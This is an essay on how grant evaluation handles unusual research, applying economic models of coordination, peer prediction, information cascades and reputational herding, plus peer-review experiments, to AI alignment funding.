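John Maynard Keynes described the problem in 1936 by comparing professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose choices came closest to the competitors' average preference, so each reader had to guess which faces the others would pick, knowing that the others were guessing too.

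*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models this with people who care partly about being right and partly about being close to everyone else. When the model is applied to grants, each evaluator scores a proposal, putting weight r (between 0 and 1) on matching the average score and weight 1 − r on matching the proposal's true quality. Everyone sees the same public evidence, such as the agenda's reputation, and each evaluator also has private evidence from reading the proposal. The public evidence has precision α and the private evidence has precision β, where higher precision means smaller errors.

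An evaluator's best score is (1 − r) times her estimate of the quality, plus r times her estimate of the average score. When everyone follows this rule, the equilibrium weight on private evidence is

β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r))

and the rest goes on public evidence. If the two kinds of evidence are equally precise, an evaluator who cares only about quality gives each a weight of 1/2. At r = 0.5 the weight on private evidence falls to 1/3, and at r = 0.8 it falls to 1/6.

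Suppose an agenda's reputation suggests a score of 3 out of 10, and an evaluator's own reading suggests 9. Her honest estimate is 6. She expects her colleagues' readings to average 6 too, so if they report honestly, their scores should average 4.5, halfway between 6 and the reputation's 3. With r = 0.8, her best score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 4.8. But if her colleagues also move their scores toward the reputation, she should go lower, to 4.3, and then to 4.1 as they adjust again. Her score eventually settles at 4. Laboratory subjects tend to reason this way for only a step or two, which would still take her most of the way from 6 to 4.

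The reviewer gives public evidence extra weight because everyone has seen it, so it helps her predict colleagues' scores as well as the proposal's quality. This hurts an agenda with a settled bad reputation more than one that few people have heard of. If the public evidence is a quarter as precise as her own reading, an honest estimate of quality would give her reading a weight of 0.8. At r = 0.8 she gives it 0.44, so her opinion still has a real influence.

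Scores also preserve information that yes-or-no answers lose. If a proposal deserves a 9 but has a reputation of 3, a large group of evaluators will give it an average of 4, while a proposal with the same reputation that deserves a 3 will average 3. A principal who knew how far the evaluators had shifted their scores toward reputation could recover the original six-point gap. In practice, principals rarely know this, and rounding or a fixed cutoff would probably hide the one-point difference. At r = 1, the scores only repeat the reputation, so the principal can't recover anything.

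### Paying more for surprising agreement

Peer prediction rules try to fix the problem while still comparing evaluators only with one another. The basic idea is to pay evaluators more for agreeing on an unexpected answer. In the worked example, evaluators like 26% of unfamiliar proposals, so the fund could pay $100/0.26 = $385 when two of them say yes and $100/0.74 = $135 when two of them say no. An evaluator who likes the proposal then expects $148 from saying yes and $83 from saying no. One who dislikes it expects $83 from yes and $106 from no. Both expect to earn more by answering honestly, if they expect their colleagues to answer honestly too.

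Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, prove a more general result for peer review. Their method uses a reviewer's mark and the common prior to calculate what marks an honest reviewer with that opinion should expect from colleagues. It then scores this forecast against each colleague's actual mark using a proper scoring rule, which gives people their highest expected score for stating their true probabilities. If reviewers initially consider every mark equally likely, the method can reduce to paying for agreement. Otherwise the payments must account for the prior.

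That is a serious difficulty for new research agendas, because the fund has to know what evaluators expected beforehand. Suppose it sets the payments above for a prior of 10%, but evaluators think only 2% of such proposals are good. An evaluator who likes one then expects $94 from saying yes and $102 from saying no, so she has a reason to hide her opinion. If the fund instead sets payments for a prior of 2% when evaluators believe 10%, those who dislike the proposal expect to earn more by saying yes. Carvalho and colleagues note that the original peer-prediction method estimates these expectations from past reviews, which may not exist if the process is new or the criteria have changed. There are hardly any past reviews for an agenda that nobody has funded before.

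The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, gets the expectations from the evaluators themselves. Each evaluator gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, her score is the logarithm of the ratio of her answer's actual share to the share the group predicted, minus a penalty for inaccurate predictions. Answers that turn out more common than predicted therefore score well.

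Suppose a large group evaluates the unfamiliar proposal. Those who like it should predict that 38% of the group will say yes, and those who dislike it should predict 22%. If the proposal is good, about 80% say yes, far more than anyone predicted, and everyone who said yes gets a high score. If it is bad, about 20% say yes, slightly fewer than predicted, and those who said yes lose a little. An evaluator who likes the proposal can expect about +0.13 from saying yes and −0.31 from saying no. She can therefore gain by supporting an unpopular proposal, as long as more people say yes than the group predicted.

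The method needs a large group, and the extra predictions take time. Researchers have since designed versions for smaller groups, which alignment funders would need because often only a few people read a given proposal closely. Evaluators must also start from roughly the same prior. A shared prior seems least likely for a strange agenda, since people with different views of the alignment problem will disagree about the agenda's chances before reading the proposal.

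Even under a correctly designed rule, evaluators can earn more by cheating. With payments of $385 and $135, honest evaluators earn about $117 each on average. If they all said yes to every unfamiliar proposal, they would each earn $385, and if they all said no, $135. They could also all follow a simple cue, such as whether the applicant works somewhere well known. The theorem in Carvalho and colleagues' paper assumes that reviewers cannot communicate and do not know who the others are, but alignment evaluators mostly know one another, and some sit on the same panels year after year.

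#### An experiment with crowdworkers

Carvalho and colleagues tested the reward on 150 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person marked three short texts from 0 to 2 for grammar, clarity and relevance to love poetry. Two texts were extracts from poems with added spelling mistakes, and the third was a list of mostly random words. Everyone earned 20 cents. One group of 50 could also earn up to 10 cents for agreeing with others in their group. A second group could earn the same bonus and read a short note saying researchers had proved that honesty was the best strategy. The control group got neither the bonus nor the note.

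The researchers compared the marks with those of five English professors and tutors. The total error, out of a possible 15, averaged 4.56 in the control group, 3.94 with the bonus and 3.40 with the bonus and the note. The group given both was clearly more accurate than the control group, but the evidence for the bonus alone was weaker (one-tailed p = 0.064). The group that read the note spent longer on the task than the control group, but people who got only the bonus did not. The researchers suggest that people with only the bonus may have been quickly guessing what their peers would say.

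So paying for agreement can improve careless reviewing, and telling people to be honest may help as much as the money. But nearly anyone can see that a list of random words makes no sense, so a reviewer of these texts had little reason to think the crowd would miss something. The experiment didn't include the case that matters for novel research, in which a careful reader sees merit where most people expect none.

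### Checking some answers against a trusted judge

A funder can avoid comparing evaluators with one another if it has a judge it trusts, even one with time for only a few proposals. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider settings such as a university course where students mark one another's work and teaching assistants can re-mark some of it. In their simplest scheme, the organiser compares an evaluator's report with the trusted judge's with some probability and rewards agreement; otherwise, the evaluator gets a reward whatever the report says. They prove that this gives stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction rules while using the trusted judge less.

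The evaluator has no reason to think about what colleagues will say, so the bad equilibria disappear. But the reward must be large enough to motivate careful work even when checks are rare. Suppose a careful review costs an evaluator $300 worth of effort and raises her chance of agreeing with the judge from 50% to 80%. If the fund checks one proposal in ten, being careful gains her on average only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the payment, so the payment has to be at least $10,000. That is a lot for one review, but a larger budget or an invitation to return next year might motivate her as well as cash.

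The fund would also have to ask evaluators for a probability instead of asking "is this proposal good?" An evaluator who gives an unfamiliar proposal a 31% chance would answer no to that question, because a competent judge will probably say no too. If she is asked for the probability and scored with a proper scoring rule, she should report 31%. Her incentive to be exact is fairly weak, though. Under one common rule with $100 at stake, reporting 10% instead would cost her about $4 on average, which a little social pressure could outweigh.

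However, Carvalho and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and Fu (2013) in which people who expected to be paid for giving answers similar to their peers' were more accurate than people who expected their answers to be compared with experts'. This may be because most people's answers on that task were right. For unusual alignment proposals, choosing the judge is the harder problem. If the judge shares the field's blind spots, evaluators will learn to share them too, so a fund might need several judges with different views of the problem.

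### Forecasting what a judge would conclude

A funder can ask evaluators to forecast what a trusted judge would conclude after studying the question, instead of asking for their own opinion and sometimes checking it. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a 2019 trial of this. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, plus one about the book's overall reliability, and recorded a first guess after spending three minutes on each.

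Nineteen forecasters, mostly from circles interested in forecasting and effective altruism, then predicted what she would believe about each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. They did not know which claims she would check, so they had reason to take care over all of them. She later spent six hours researching eight claims chosen at random. Before reaching a verdict, she could read the forecasters' sources and facts but not their opinions. She saw their opinions afterwards and never changed her mind.

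The forecasters' average prediction scored about −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, roughly the score for being 70% confident and right. Her own first guesses scored about −4, similar to the score for giving an event a 5% chance and then seeing it happen. A group of paid crowdworkers, added after the first trial, also scored about −4, though they worked under several disadvantages. The nineteen forecasters cost about 20% more than having her do the research herself. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions, so a smaller group might have been much cheaper.

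Forecasters earned a base fee plus money in proportion to how far they beat the group's average forecast, so copying the group earned them nothing extra. Suppose the group gives an unfamiliar proposal a 10% chance of approval and one evaluator, having read it, thinks 31%. With a logarithmic score, she gains about 1.1 points over the group if the judge approves and loses about 0.3 if not. By her own estimate, she gains 0.16 on average. This reverses the incentive in the worked example, because she now profits from disagreeing with her colleagues when she has good reason to.

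She still has to predict the judge. If the judge will dismiss the proposal after a few minutes, the best forecast is a dismissal. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Ozzie Gooen argues that forecasters will generally prefer a judge who reads what they have found and adds little new information, because new information makes the result more random without changing what a well-calibrated forecaster should say. Gooen suggests that organisers can therefore spend less on the judge, whose main job would be to check that the forecasts were reasonable. This works when the forecasters are collectively well informed, but if they have all overlooked the same merit in a proposal, a judge who relies on their research will probably overlook it too.

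The trial was small, and its organisers called it an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment. It also used factual claims about history, which are easier to check than whether a research agenda is promising. A commenter wanted to see the same design tried on grants, which seems worth doing, particularly if the fund chose some unusual proposals for the judge to study in depth.

### Rewarding results

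Rewarding results lets people gain from having been right when others were wrong. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) model how this affects what scientists choose to study. They value an experiment by how much its result improves people's beliefs. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess the result from what they already believe, while reviewers of finished work can see it.

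Suppose reviewers give a claim a 20% chance of being true, while a researcher is certain it is true and can run an experiment that would settle the matter. In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, the value of learning the truth is the square of how far a belief moves. If the claim is true, the reviewers' belief moves from 0.2 to 1, which is worth 0.8² = 0.64. If it is false, their belief moves from 0.2 to 0, which is worth 0.2² = 0.04. The researcher therefore expects the experiment to be worth 0.64, but the reviewers expect only 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. They would rather fund an experiment on a claim they give a 50% chance, which is worth 0.25, so they turn down the researcher's proposal even though the finished project would be worth more to them if the researcher is right.

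These reviewers are honest, and nobody pays them to agree. So a fund that stopped rewarding agreement entirely would still be somewhat biased against ideas its evaluators thought unlikely. Judging finished work also has limits. Gross and Bergstrom find that when a community is almost certain about something, it dismisses a surprising result as a fluke unless the evidence is very strong, so researchers who want recognition avoid those questions too.

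They also suggest a simple improvement to the review of proposals. Funders could tell reviewers to consider the whole field's beliefs, which Gross and Bergstrom say reviewers often neglect to do. Imagine that 70% of a field is convinced there is no life on Mars, 30% is convinced there is, and someone proposes a definitive test. If reviewers ask what they would learn themselves, both sides expect to learn nothing, and neither supports the proposal. If they ask how many colleagues would change their minds, each side expects the test to convert everyone on the other. Averaged across reviewers, the share of the field expected to change its mind is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A decisive test of whether mechanistic interpretability works could likewise look pointless to both its convinced supporters and its convinced critics if they considered only what they would learn themselves.

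Rewarding results can also make researchers cautious. In a later paper, *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom point out that when a project fails, outsiders can't easily tell whether the researcher tried something bold or did very little. Rewarding only visible success therefore pushes researchers toward projects that will produce something. In their model, a central planner could fix this by giving far more prestige to breakthroughs and less to incremental advances. Science has no such planner, but a wealthy donor could do part of that job with money.

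Evaluators face the same problem. A fund manager whose budget depends on a respectable success rate will avoid long shots, while one who gets more credit for bigger successes can tolerate many failures. Rewarding outcomes therefore helps novel agendas only if a big success counts for much more than a small one.

### Prizes for finished work

The Corrigibility Research Fund is trying outcome rewards on a small scale. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund (2026)*, its manager, Max Harms, planned to give at least $200,000 during 2026, about half in grants and half in retroactive prizes for research done that year. Nobody has to apply for a prize; Harms looks for good work on forums and preprint sites, and readers can recommend it. The same work can win more than once, possibly in later years. According to Manifund, the fund had paid $75,000 in prizes by the end of September and hoped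 to award more than $60,000 in December.

Harms relies on prizes because good work is easier to recognise once it is finished, prizes can attract many people for each dollar spent, and researchers don't have to write applications. A prize can also reach someone whose proposal would have sounded hopeless. According to a comment under *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms has already set aside some prize money for a critic of corrigibility. This is a good sign that the fund will pay for views its manager doesn't share.

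The main drawback of prizes is that researchers have to pay for the work first. Suppose a project costs a researcher $30,000 in lost salary and has a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize. The prize would have to be $300,000 for the researcher to break even on average, more than twice the fund's planned prize money for the whole year. The fund's prizes can top up a salary or reward work that someone wanted to do anyway, but they can't support projects with a low chance of success by themselves. The fund accepts this, and hopes that grants will get projects started and prizes will support them further once they have gone well. But *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports that the first grant round drew requests for about $2.5 million, nearly twenty times what the fund awarded.

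Some larger prizes pay for future research instead. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares research funded by three Spinoza prizes, which give leading scientists in the Netherlands money for further work, with five projects funded by competitive grants. The grant applicants expected review panels to be conservative, so they designed their projects to survive if the risky parts failed. Eight cases are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that an evaluator's expected taste can change a project before anyone has evaluated it. Prizes like these avoid that problem, but they go to people who are already famous, so they wouldn't help a newcomer with a strange agenda.

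A retroactive prize can also leave researchers guessing what a judge will like. Harms writes in the announcement that funding is unlikely for work incompatible with mainstream machine learning, or for theory too esoteric to interest "someone like Joe Carlsmith", a philosopher who writes about AI risk. Harms decides alone, subject to final approval by the fund's host organisation, so a researcher who wants a prize has to predict Harms's taste. These limits are a reasonable way to keep a small fund focused, but someone with an unusual theory of corrigibility faces much the same obstacle whether they seek funding before or after doing the work.

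How much of the problem remains depends on what the judge learns in between. If a researcher claims that a new training method makes models accept correction, other people can test it, and a judge who expected it to fail can see that it works. If the result is a conceptual argument about far more capable systems, a judge may know little more in December than in June, and will probably still rely on the same prior as everyone else. LessWrong's yearly review of old posts comes after a longer delay. A comment under *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, the announcement of an earlier alignment prize's results, says that the review picks out posts that have held up over time, and that the announcement would not be eligible until the end of the following year.

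Longer waits increase the cost to researchers, so the Corrigibility Research Fund would like investors to pay for projects at the start in return for a share of any later prize, an arrangement similar to an impact certificate. Investors would then act as evaluators, profiting when they find work that a future judge will value and other investors have missed. If the judge decides within months, this is close to a Speculation Grant, and the investor will mostly predict current opinion. If the judge waits five years, an investor can profit from an agenda that everyone else dismisses today, but must trust that the prize fund will still exist. Harms says that the fund's long-term finances are not guaranteed.

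## Herding among evaluators who see each other's decisions

Evaluators can reach the same verdict even when nobody rewards them for agreeing. If they decide one after another and can see what the others decided, each has good reason to count the earlier verdicts as evidence. After a few matching verdicts, that evidence can outweigh whatever a later evaluator learns by reading the proposal. She then copies the others, in what economists call an information cascade, and nobody finds out what she thought.

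### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose in a fixed order whether to adopt something equally likely to be good or bad. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model. To apply the model to grants, suppose several funders consider the same proposal in turn. Each reads it and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. Each can also see whether earlier funders said yes or no, but not why. A funder whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

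The first funder follows her impression. If she says yes and the second funder also likes the proposal, he says yes too. If he dislikes it, his impression cancels hers out and he flips a coin. Once both have said yes, the third funder should say yes even if she dislikes the proposal, because the first yes certainly came from a good impression and the second probably did. The fourth funder knows that the third would have said yes regardless, so he learns nothing from her decision and also says yes whatever his own impression, as does everyone after him. Two initial refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two funders disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

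For a good proposal, the first two funders start a cascade of approvals 59.5% of the time and a cascade of refusals 19.5% of the time. In the other 21% of cases they disagree, and the next two funders face the same odds. So about 25% (19.5/79) of the cascades that eventually form are wrong.

A long line of funders who see each other's decisions does barely better than one funder deciding alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time. If the same funders voted without seeing each other's decisions, the majority would be wrong 16% of the time with five voters, 8% with eleven and under 3% with twenty-one. In a cascade, the later funders' impressions are just as good but don't affect anyone's decision.

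Unfamiliar proposals do worse. Suppose funders initially give a proposal a 40% chance of being good instead of 50%, and approve it only if their final estimate is at least 50%. If the first funder refuses, the second should refuse even if she likes it, because her good impression only brings the estimate back to 40%. One refusal is now enough to start a cascade of refusals, while a cascade of approvals still takes two approvals. Even though every funder is honestly trying to pick good research, a good proposal that starts at 40% has a 38% chance of ending in a cascade of refusals, compared with 25% for one that starts at 50%.

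The order in which people decide also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the person with the most accurate judgement goes first, the second person defers to that judgement and so does everyone after. Later people would be better off if the first person were slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second would then use her own impression. It might therefore help to have the least expert evaluators decide first, although Bikhchandani and colleagues admit it is hard to see how that order would arise by itself. In alignment funding, smaller funders have an obvious reason to follow Coefficient Giving, which has specialist staff.

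Cascades depend on people seeing little more than each other's yes-or-no decisions. If each funder could see the earlier funders' impressions, enough contrary impressions would correct a mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite a proof by Lee (1991) that people generally converge on the right choice when they can choose from a continuous range, such as any size of grant. Funders who share scores and written reasons should therefore lose less information than funders who share only their decisions.

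### Why cascades break easily

A cascade rests on the impressions of the first few people, however many follow them. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one piece of public evidence, even if it is slightly weaker than a single person's impression, can make the next person use her own judgement again. In one of their examples, impressions are right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, the 1,000th person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% if one piece of public evidence appears per 1,000 people on average, and to 98% if ten do.

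If most funders have dismissed an agenda, one convincing experiment could quickly change their minds. That is encouraging for research that has already started, but after a cascade of refusals nobody pays for the experiment. A mistaken cascade of approvals is easier to correct because the funded researchers produce results that may show the agenda isn't working. Funders could therefore take longer to correct a mistaken rejection of a new agenda than mistaken support for a popular one.

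Weak public evidence can also do harm if it arrives before anyone has decided. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which such evidence makes the first person's decision so much less informative that the second person ends up worse off. An early rumour that an agenda is hopeless could have this effect if it persuades the first funder to reject the proposal regardless of her own opinion of it.

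### Copying to protect a reputation

Evaluators may also copy each other to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who want to look competent may mimic other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, some managers are smart and some aren't, and no one, including the managers, knows which are which. Smart managers tend to make the same mistakes because they respond to the same real evidence. A manager who is wrong alone therefore looks incompetent, whereas one who makes the same mistake as everyone else may have been smart but unlucky.

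For example, suppose half of all evaluators are skilled. Skilled evaluators all reach the same verdict on a given proposal, which is right 80% of the time, and the others guess at random. Two evaluators give verdicts, and everyone later learns whether the research was good. If observers assume that both verdicts were sincere, these are the chances they should give that the second evaluator is skilled:

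| | First evaluator was right | First evaluator was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second evaluator was right | 65% | 53% |
| Second evaluator was wrong | 13% | 46% |

The second evaluator's rating barely falls from its original 50% if both evaluators are wrong, but it is ruined if only she is wrong. She also gains more when both are right than when only she is. If her impression contradicts the first evaluator's verdict and she thinks either could be right, she can expect a rating of about 56% if she copies him and 33% if she doesn't.

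Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this kind of herding doesn't generally require smart managers to share their mistakes, contrary to what Scharfstein and Stein had thought. An evaluator who wants to look accurate will name whichever outcome she thinks more likely, and an earlier verdict can be enough to determine which one that is. Shared mistakes strengthen the herding, but they are necessary only in the special case where the starting odds are exactly even.

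In both models, observers eventually see the outcome. In alignment research that may take many years, and until then they can judge evaluators only by their verdicts. In the example above, observers who never learn the outcome should give the second evaluator a 60% chance of being skilled if she agreed with the first and 33% if she disagreed. Agreeing therefore improves her reputation, even though nobody set up a reward for agreement.

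An evaluator sometimes does better by standing out. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is most valuable when she is the only smart one, which gives her a reason to contradict the expert before her. In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, decision makers who care about their reputations contradict others' recommendations too often, and some refuse free advice so that they can be seen to act alone. According to *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, people with strong reputations herd less, partly because they can survive a bad outcome, and people whose information is highly correlated herd more.

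A junior grantmaker on a salary probably has more to lose by being wrong alone. A well-known researcher with a personal grant budget may want to be the one who found something everybody else missed, and can survive a few failures. Giving budgets to such people should help unusual agendas. But someone who dissents to look clever is also ignoring evidence, and could just as easily turn down a good proposal because it is popular.

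### Whether to defer to another funder

Alignment funders often know what others have decided, as speculators and Lightcone Commons' evaluators usually do. An applicant who applies to several funders may also have to explain why earlier ones said no.

Funders are right to treat another funder's refusal as evidence against a proposal. Suppose a proposal has an even chance of being good, and five funders each form an independent impression of it that is right 70% of the time. If four turn it down on that basis and the fifth likes it, the chance that it is good is only about 7%. If all five ignored each other's decisions and funded whatever they liked, a bad proposal would have an 83% chance of finding at least one backer.

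But the four refusals may not have been independent. If the third and fourth funders were copying the first two, as the cascade model describes, the fifth funder should put the chance that the proposal is good at 43%. That is easily high enough to fund a cheap project with a large possible benefit. She sees four refusals whether or not they were independent, so she needs to find out who read the proposal and why they said no. A refusal is almost no evidence about a project's quality if the project was outside the fund's remit, or if the fund rejects nearly everyone, as grantmaking.ai does. Several funders also share judges, so three refusals may reflect one person's opinion.

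Deferring to other funders makes more sense if the project could do harm, because one overly optimistic funder can cause damage that all the others tried to avoid. If the worst outcome is wasted money, an occasional mistaken grant matters much less, and the research may still teach people something.

A funder can defer to other funders without hiding her own opinion. If she likes a proposal but declines it because four others turned it down, she can tell the next funder so. The next funder then learns that one more reader liked it, which a refusal without explanation would have hidden. The only drawback for her is perhaps some embarrassment.

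### What reviewers do when they see other people's scores

Economists' models assume that people respond rationally to each other's verdicts, while experiments measure how much real reviewers change their verdicts after seeing those of others. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of randomised trials in working peer-review systems, describes the causal evidence as limited. None of the trials below involved alignment funders.

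In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran an experiment in a real competition for short proposals to solve health problems with computers. They recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to review 47 proposals. Each reviewer first scored a proposal alone, from 1 to 8. Most then saw a range of scores supposedly from other reviewers, and could change their own. The researchers had made up the range, which always lay entirely above or below the reviewer's own score. A control group saw only their own scores again.

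Reviewers who saw the invented scores changed their own 47% of the time, nearly always by one point and toward the others, while nobody in the control group changed theirs. The reviewers were anonymous to each other, so they had little social reason to conform and were probably treating the scores as evidence. Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education that it is generally good to take other experts' opinions into account (*Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*).

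Female reviewers changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the gap was largest in male-dominated fields. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs roughly 25 percentage points less often than the rest. So when reviewers see each other's scores, the final average gives extra weight to the most cited reviewers, whether or not they are right about the proposal.

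Reviewers also lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time, which puts divisive proposals at a disadvantage. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 8 and two give it 2, for an average of 5. If reviewers change their scores at these rates, by one point each, the average falls to 4.8. A proposal that everyone rated 5 stays at 5 if nobody has a reason to change. Even that small a gap could decide which proposal gets a grant when money is tight.

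*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined data from this competition with data from a second, in which 92 evaluators reviewed 50 proposals on the microbes in the human body for awards of up to $50,000. In the second competition, the researchers randomly showed evaluators low, middling or high scores. Across both competitions, evaluators who saw scores lower than their own lowered theirs by an average of 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own.

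Evaluators who saw lower scores often went looking for faults. One had given a proposal 5 out of 9, saw scores of 1 to 3, and lowered the score to 3 after pointing out that the applicants hadn't controlled for a confounding factor. The flaw may well have been real, but the low scores that prompted the search were made up. Evaluators who saw higher scores were more likely to say they were confident in their judgement, and they spent less of their explanation on the proposal itself.

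The bias toward criticism may be smaller than the main figures suggest. Only proposals with middling initial scores could be randomly assigned either higher or lower invented scores. For those proposals, evaluators lowered their scores by 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, which is nearly the same amount. A comparison of the same evaluators across different proposals gave a larger gap, 0.91 down against 0.51 up. Lane and colleagues also didn't measure how risky or novel the proposals were. They infer that sharing scores favours conservative projects because it favours projects with few weaknesses. That is plausible, but a project with few weaknesses isn't necessarily conservative.

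Even modest changes in scores can change who wins. Lane and colleagues looked at 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match other reviewers' real scores. Evaluators lowered their scores in 25% of these reviews and raised them in 9%. In each competition, 40% of the proposals that would have won on the original scores lost their places, though that was only four of ten winners in one and two of five in the other.

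### A trial that found no herding

The largest experiment tested whether the first person to speak in a discussion sways the decision. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) randomly split 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers had disagreed into two groups at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked each paper's most positive reviewer to open the discussion in one group, and its most negative reviewer in the other. They later asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to join, so that the same kinds of people took part in both groups.

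The requests worked well, with the most positive reviewer opening 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. Papers in the first group were accepted less often, 21% against 25%, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). If reviewers had followed the opening speaker, the first group should have had the higher rate. Given the size of the trial, a favourable opening speaker is unlikely to give a paper a substantial advantage.

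The spread of reviewers' scores on each paper still fell by about a fifth during the discussion, and the reviewers who spoke first moved toward the average along with everyone else. Stelmakh and colleagues found much the same convergence as Teplitskiy's team, but no special influence for whoever spoke first.

All the ICML reviewers had written their own reviews before the discussion began, and they could read each other's. So the first to speak was repeating an opinion the others had probably already seen, and was one of three or four reviewers who were known to disagree. In the medical experiments, evaluators saw a group that seemed unanimously against them and gave no arguments they could answer. Such a group should be more persuasive, and it is closer to what a funder sees when several others have turned a proposal down.

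The conference results also give some reason to doubt that criticism always outweighs praise. If it did, average scores should have fallen during the discussion, but they rose by 0.01 in both groups. However, authors had just replied to their reviewers, which might have raised scores enough to hide a drop caused by the discussion. The papers were also finished, so reviewers could argue about results, which a grant proposal doesn't yet have.

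Earlier laboratory studies found that the first proposal made in a group strongly influences the group's decision. In most of them, people chose for themselves whether to go first, and those who did may already have been more assertive. Stelmakh and colleagues avoided this self-selection by choosing who spoke first. A funding panel whose most confident member always speaks first may therefore still herd in a way that the trial was not designed to detect.

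A group can agree after a discussion without having found the right answer. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of doctors reviewed the quality of medical care. Discussion made the two doctors in a pair agree more, but different pairs agreed with each other no more than before. If discussion had led each pair toward the truth, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

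### Scoring independently before discussion

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to submit sealed scores before they see anyone else's. The funder can then see from the initial scores that two evaluators strongly favored a proposal, even if they later defer to the group. Lane and colleagues point out that changing the format of an evaluation costs little compared with setting aside money for risky research, which is funders' usual response to conservatism.

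Sealed evaluations, in which evaluators can't see each other's decisions, take more reading. In the cascade model with 70% accuracy, a fund that asked evaluators one at a time and stopped when a cascade formed would need about 2.5 readings per proposal and get 25% of its decisions wrong. Five sealed readings would cut the error rate to 16%. If each reading takes two hours, 100 proposals would need 1,000 hours instead of about 500. The extra time may be worthwhile for large grants, but probably not for a $5,000 one.

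Sealed scores also stop evaluators from correcting each other. One evaluator may know that a similar experiment has already failed, or may see the point of an idea that confused everyone else. The funder should therefore allow discussion after the first scores are in, keep both sets of scores, and ask anyone who changes a score to explain why. An evaluator who learns a new fact has a good reason to change a score, but shouldn't lower it just because the others were less keen, since the funder can already see their scores. The funder could also award part of the money on the first scores alone, so that discussion could not remove every unusual proposal.

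The Survival and Flourishing Fund could fairly easily learn which projects gain or lose money because of its recommenders' discussions. It would need to save the curves that recommenders draw before their meetings and run its software on both the first and final versions. After a few years, it could check which version had picked better research.

Separate funders would find it harder to keep their verdicts private, because they need to know about each other's grants to avoid paying for the same work twice. They could agree to withhold their verdicts until a common date and then settle who pays. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the first several people decide without seeing each other's decisions and everyone later sees them all. If the first five funders did this, later ones would start from five verdicts that each reflect a funder's own assessment, instead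 of two, and would be wrong about 16% of the time instead of 25%. But the early funders would have less information to decide with, and applicants would have to wait, which some can't do.

Hiding evaluators' scores from each other doesn't make their opinions independent if they have all heard the same things about an agenda beforehand. Five people who share a low opinion of a field will give its proposals five low scores, whether or not they see each other's. If the funder also rewards them for agreeing, they can still base their scores on guesses about what the others will give, as in Keynes's beauty contest.

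## What studies of peer review find about novel research

Evaluators who score alone, with no reward for agreeing, may still mark down unusual research. Most studies of grant competitions have found some penalty for the most unusual proposals or applicants, though its size depends heavily on the statistical analysis. But journals seem to accept novel papers slightly more often than conventional ones. None of these studies covered alignment research, but they give a rough idea of how evaluators treat novelty without such a reward.

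### How researchers measure novelty

*How should novelty be valued in science?* points out that scientists call research novel both when it shows a familiar effect in a new system and when it tests a hypothesis nobody has thought of before. Studies of peer review need a measure they can count, so most treat a new idea as a new combination of old ones and look for unusual pairings in a document's subject matter or references.

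In one method of measuring novelty, a librarian tags each proposal with terms from a standard medical vocabulary, and a computer checks which pairs of terms have never appeared together in a published paper. Other methods use the journals that a paper cites. Brian Uzzi and colleagues calculate how rare each pair of cited journals is, compared with what random citing would produce. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan count only pairs that no earlier paper has cited together, and give more weight to pairs of journals from distant fields.

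These measures can miss the kind of novelty that matters most. A paper that rejects a field's main assumption scores as conventional if it cites the field's usual journals. The measures also give high novelty scores to pointless mixtures of two distant subjects. They work better when averaged over thousands of papers than when used to judge a single one.

Citations are also better suited to measuring the novelty of finished papers than of proposals. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), which studies education research, argues for comparing a proposal's text with that of previously funded proposals. On that measure, an idea that funders have repeatedly rejected still counts as new if they have never funded anything similar.

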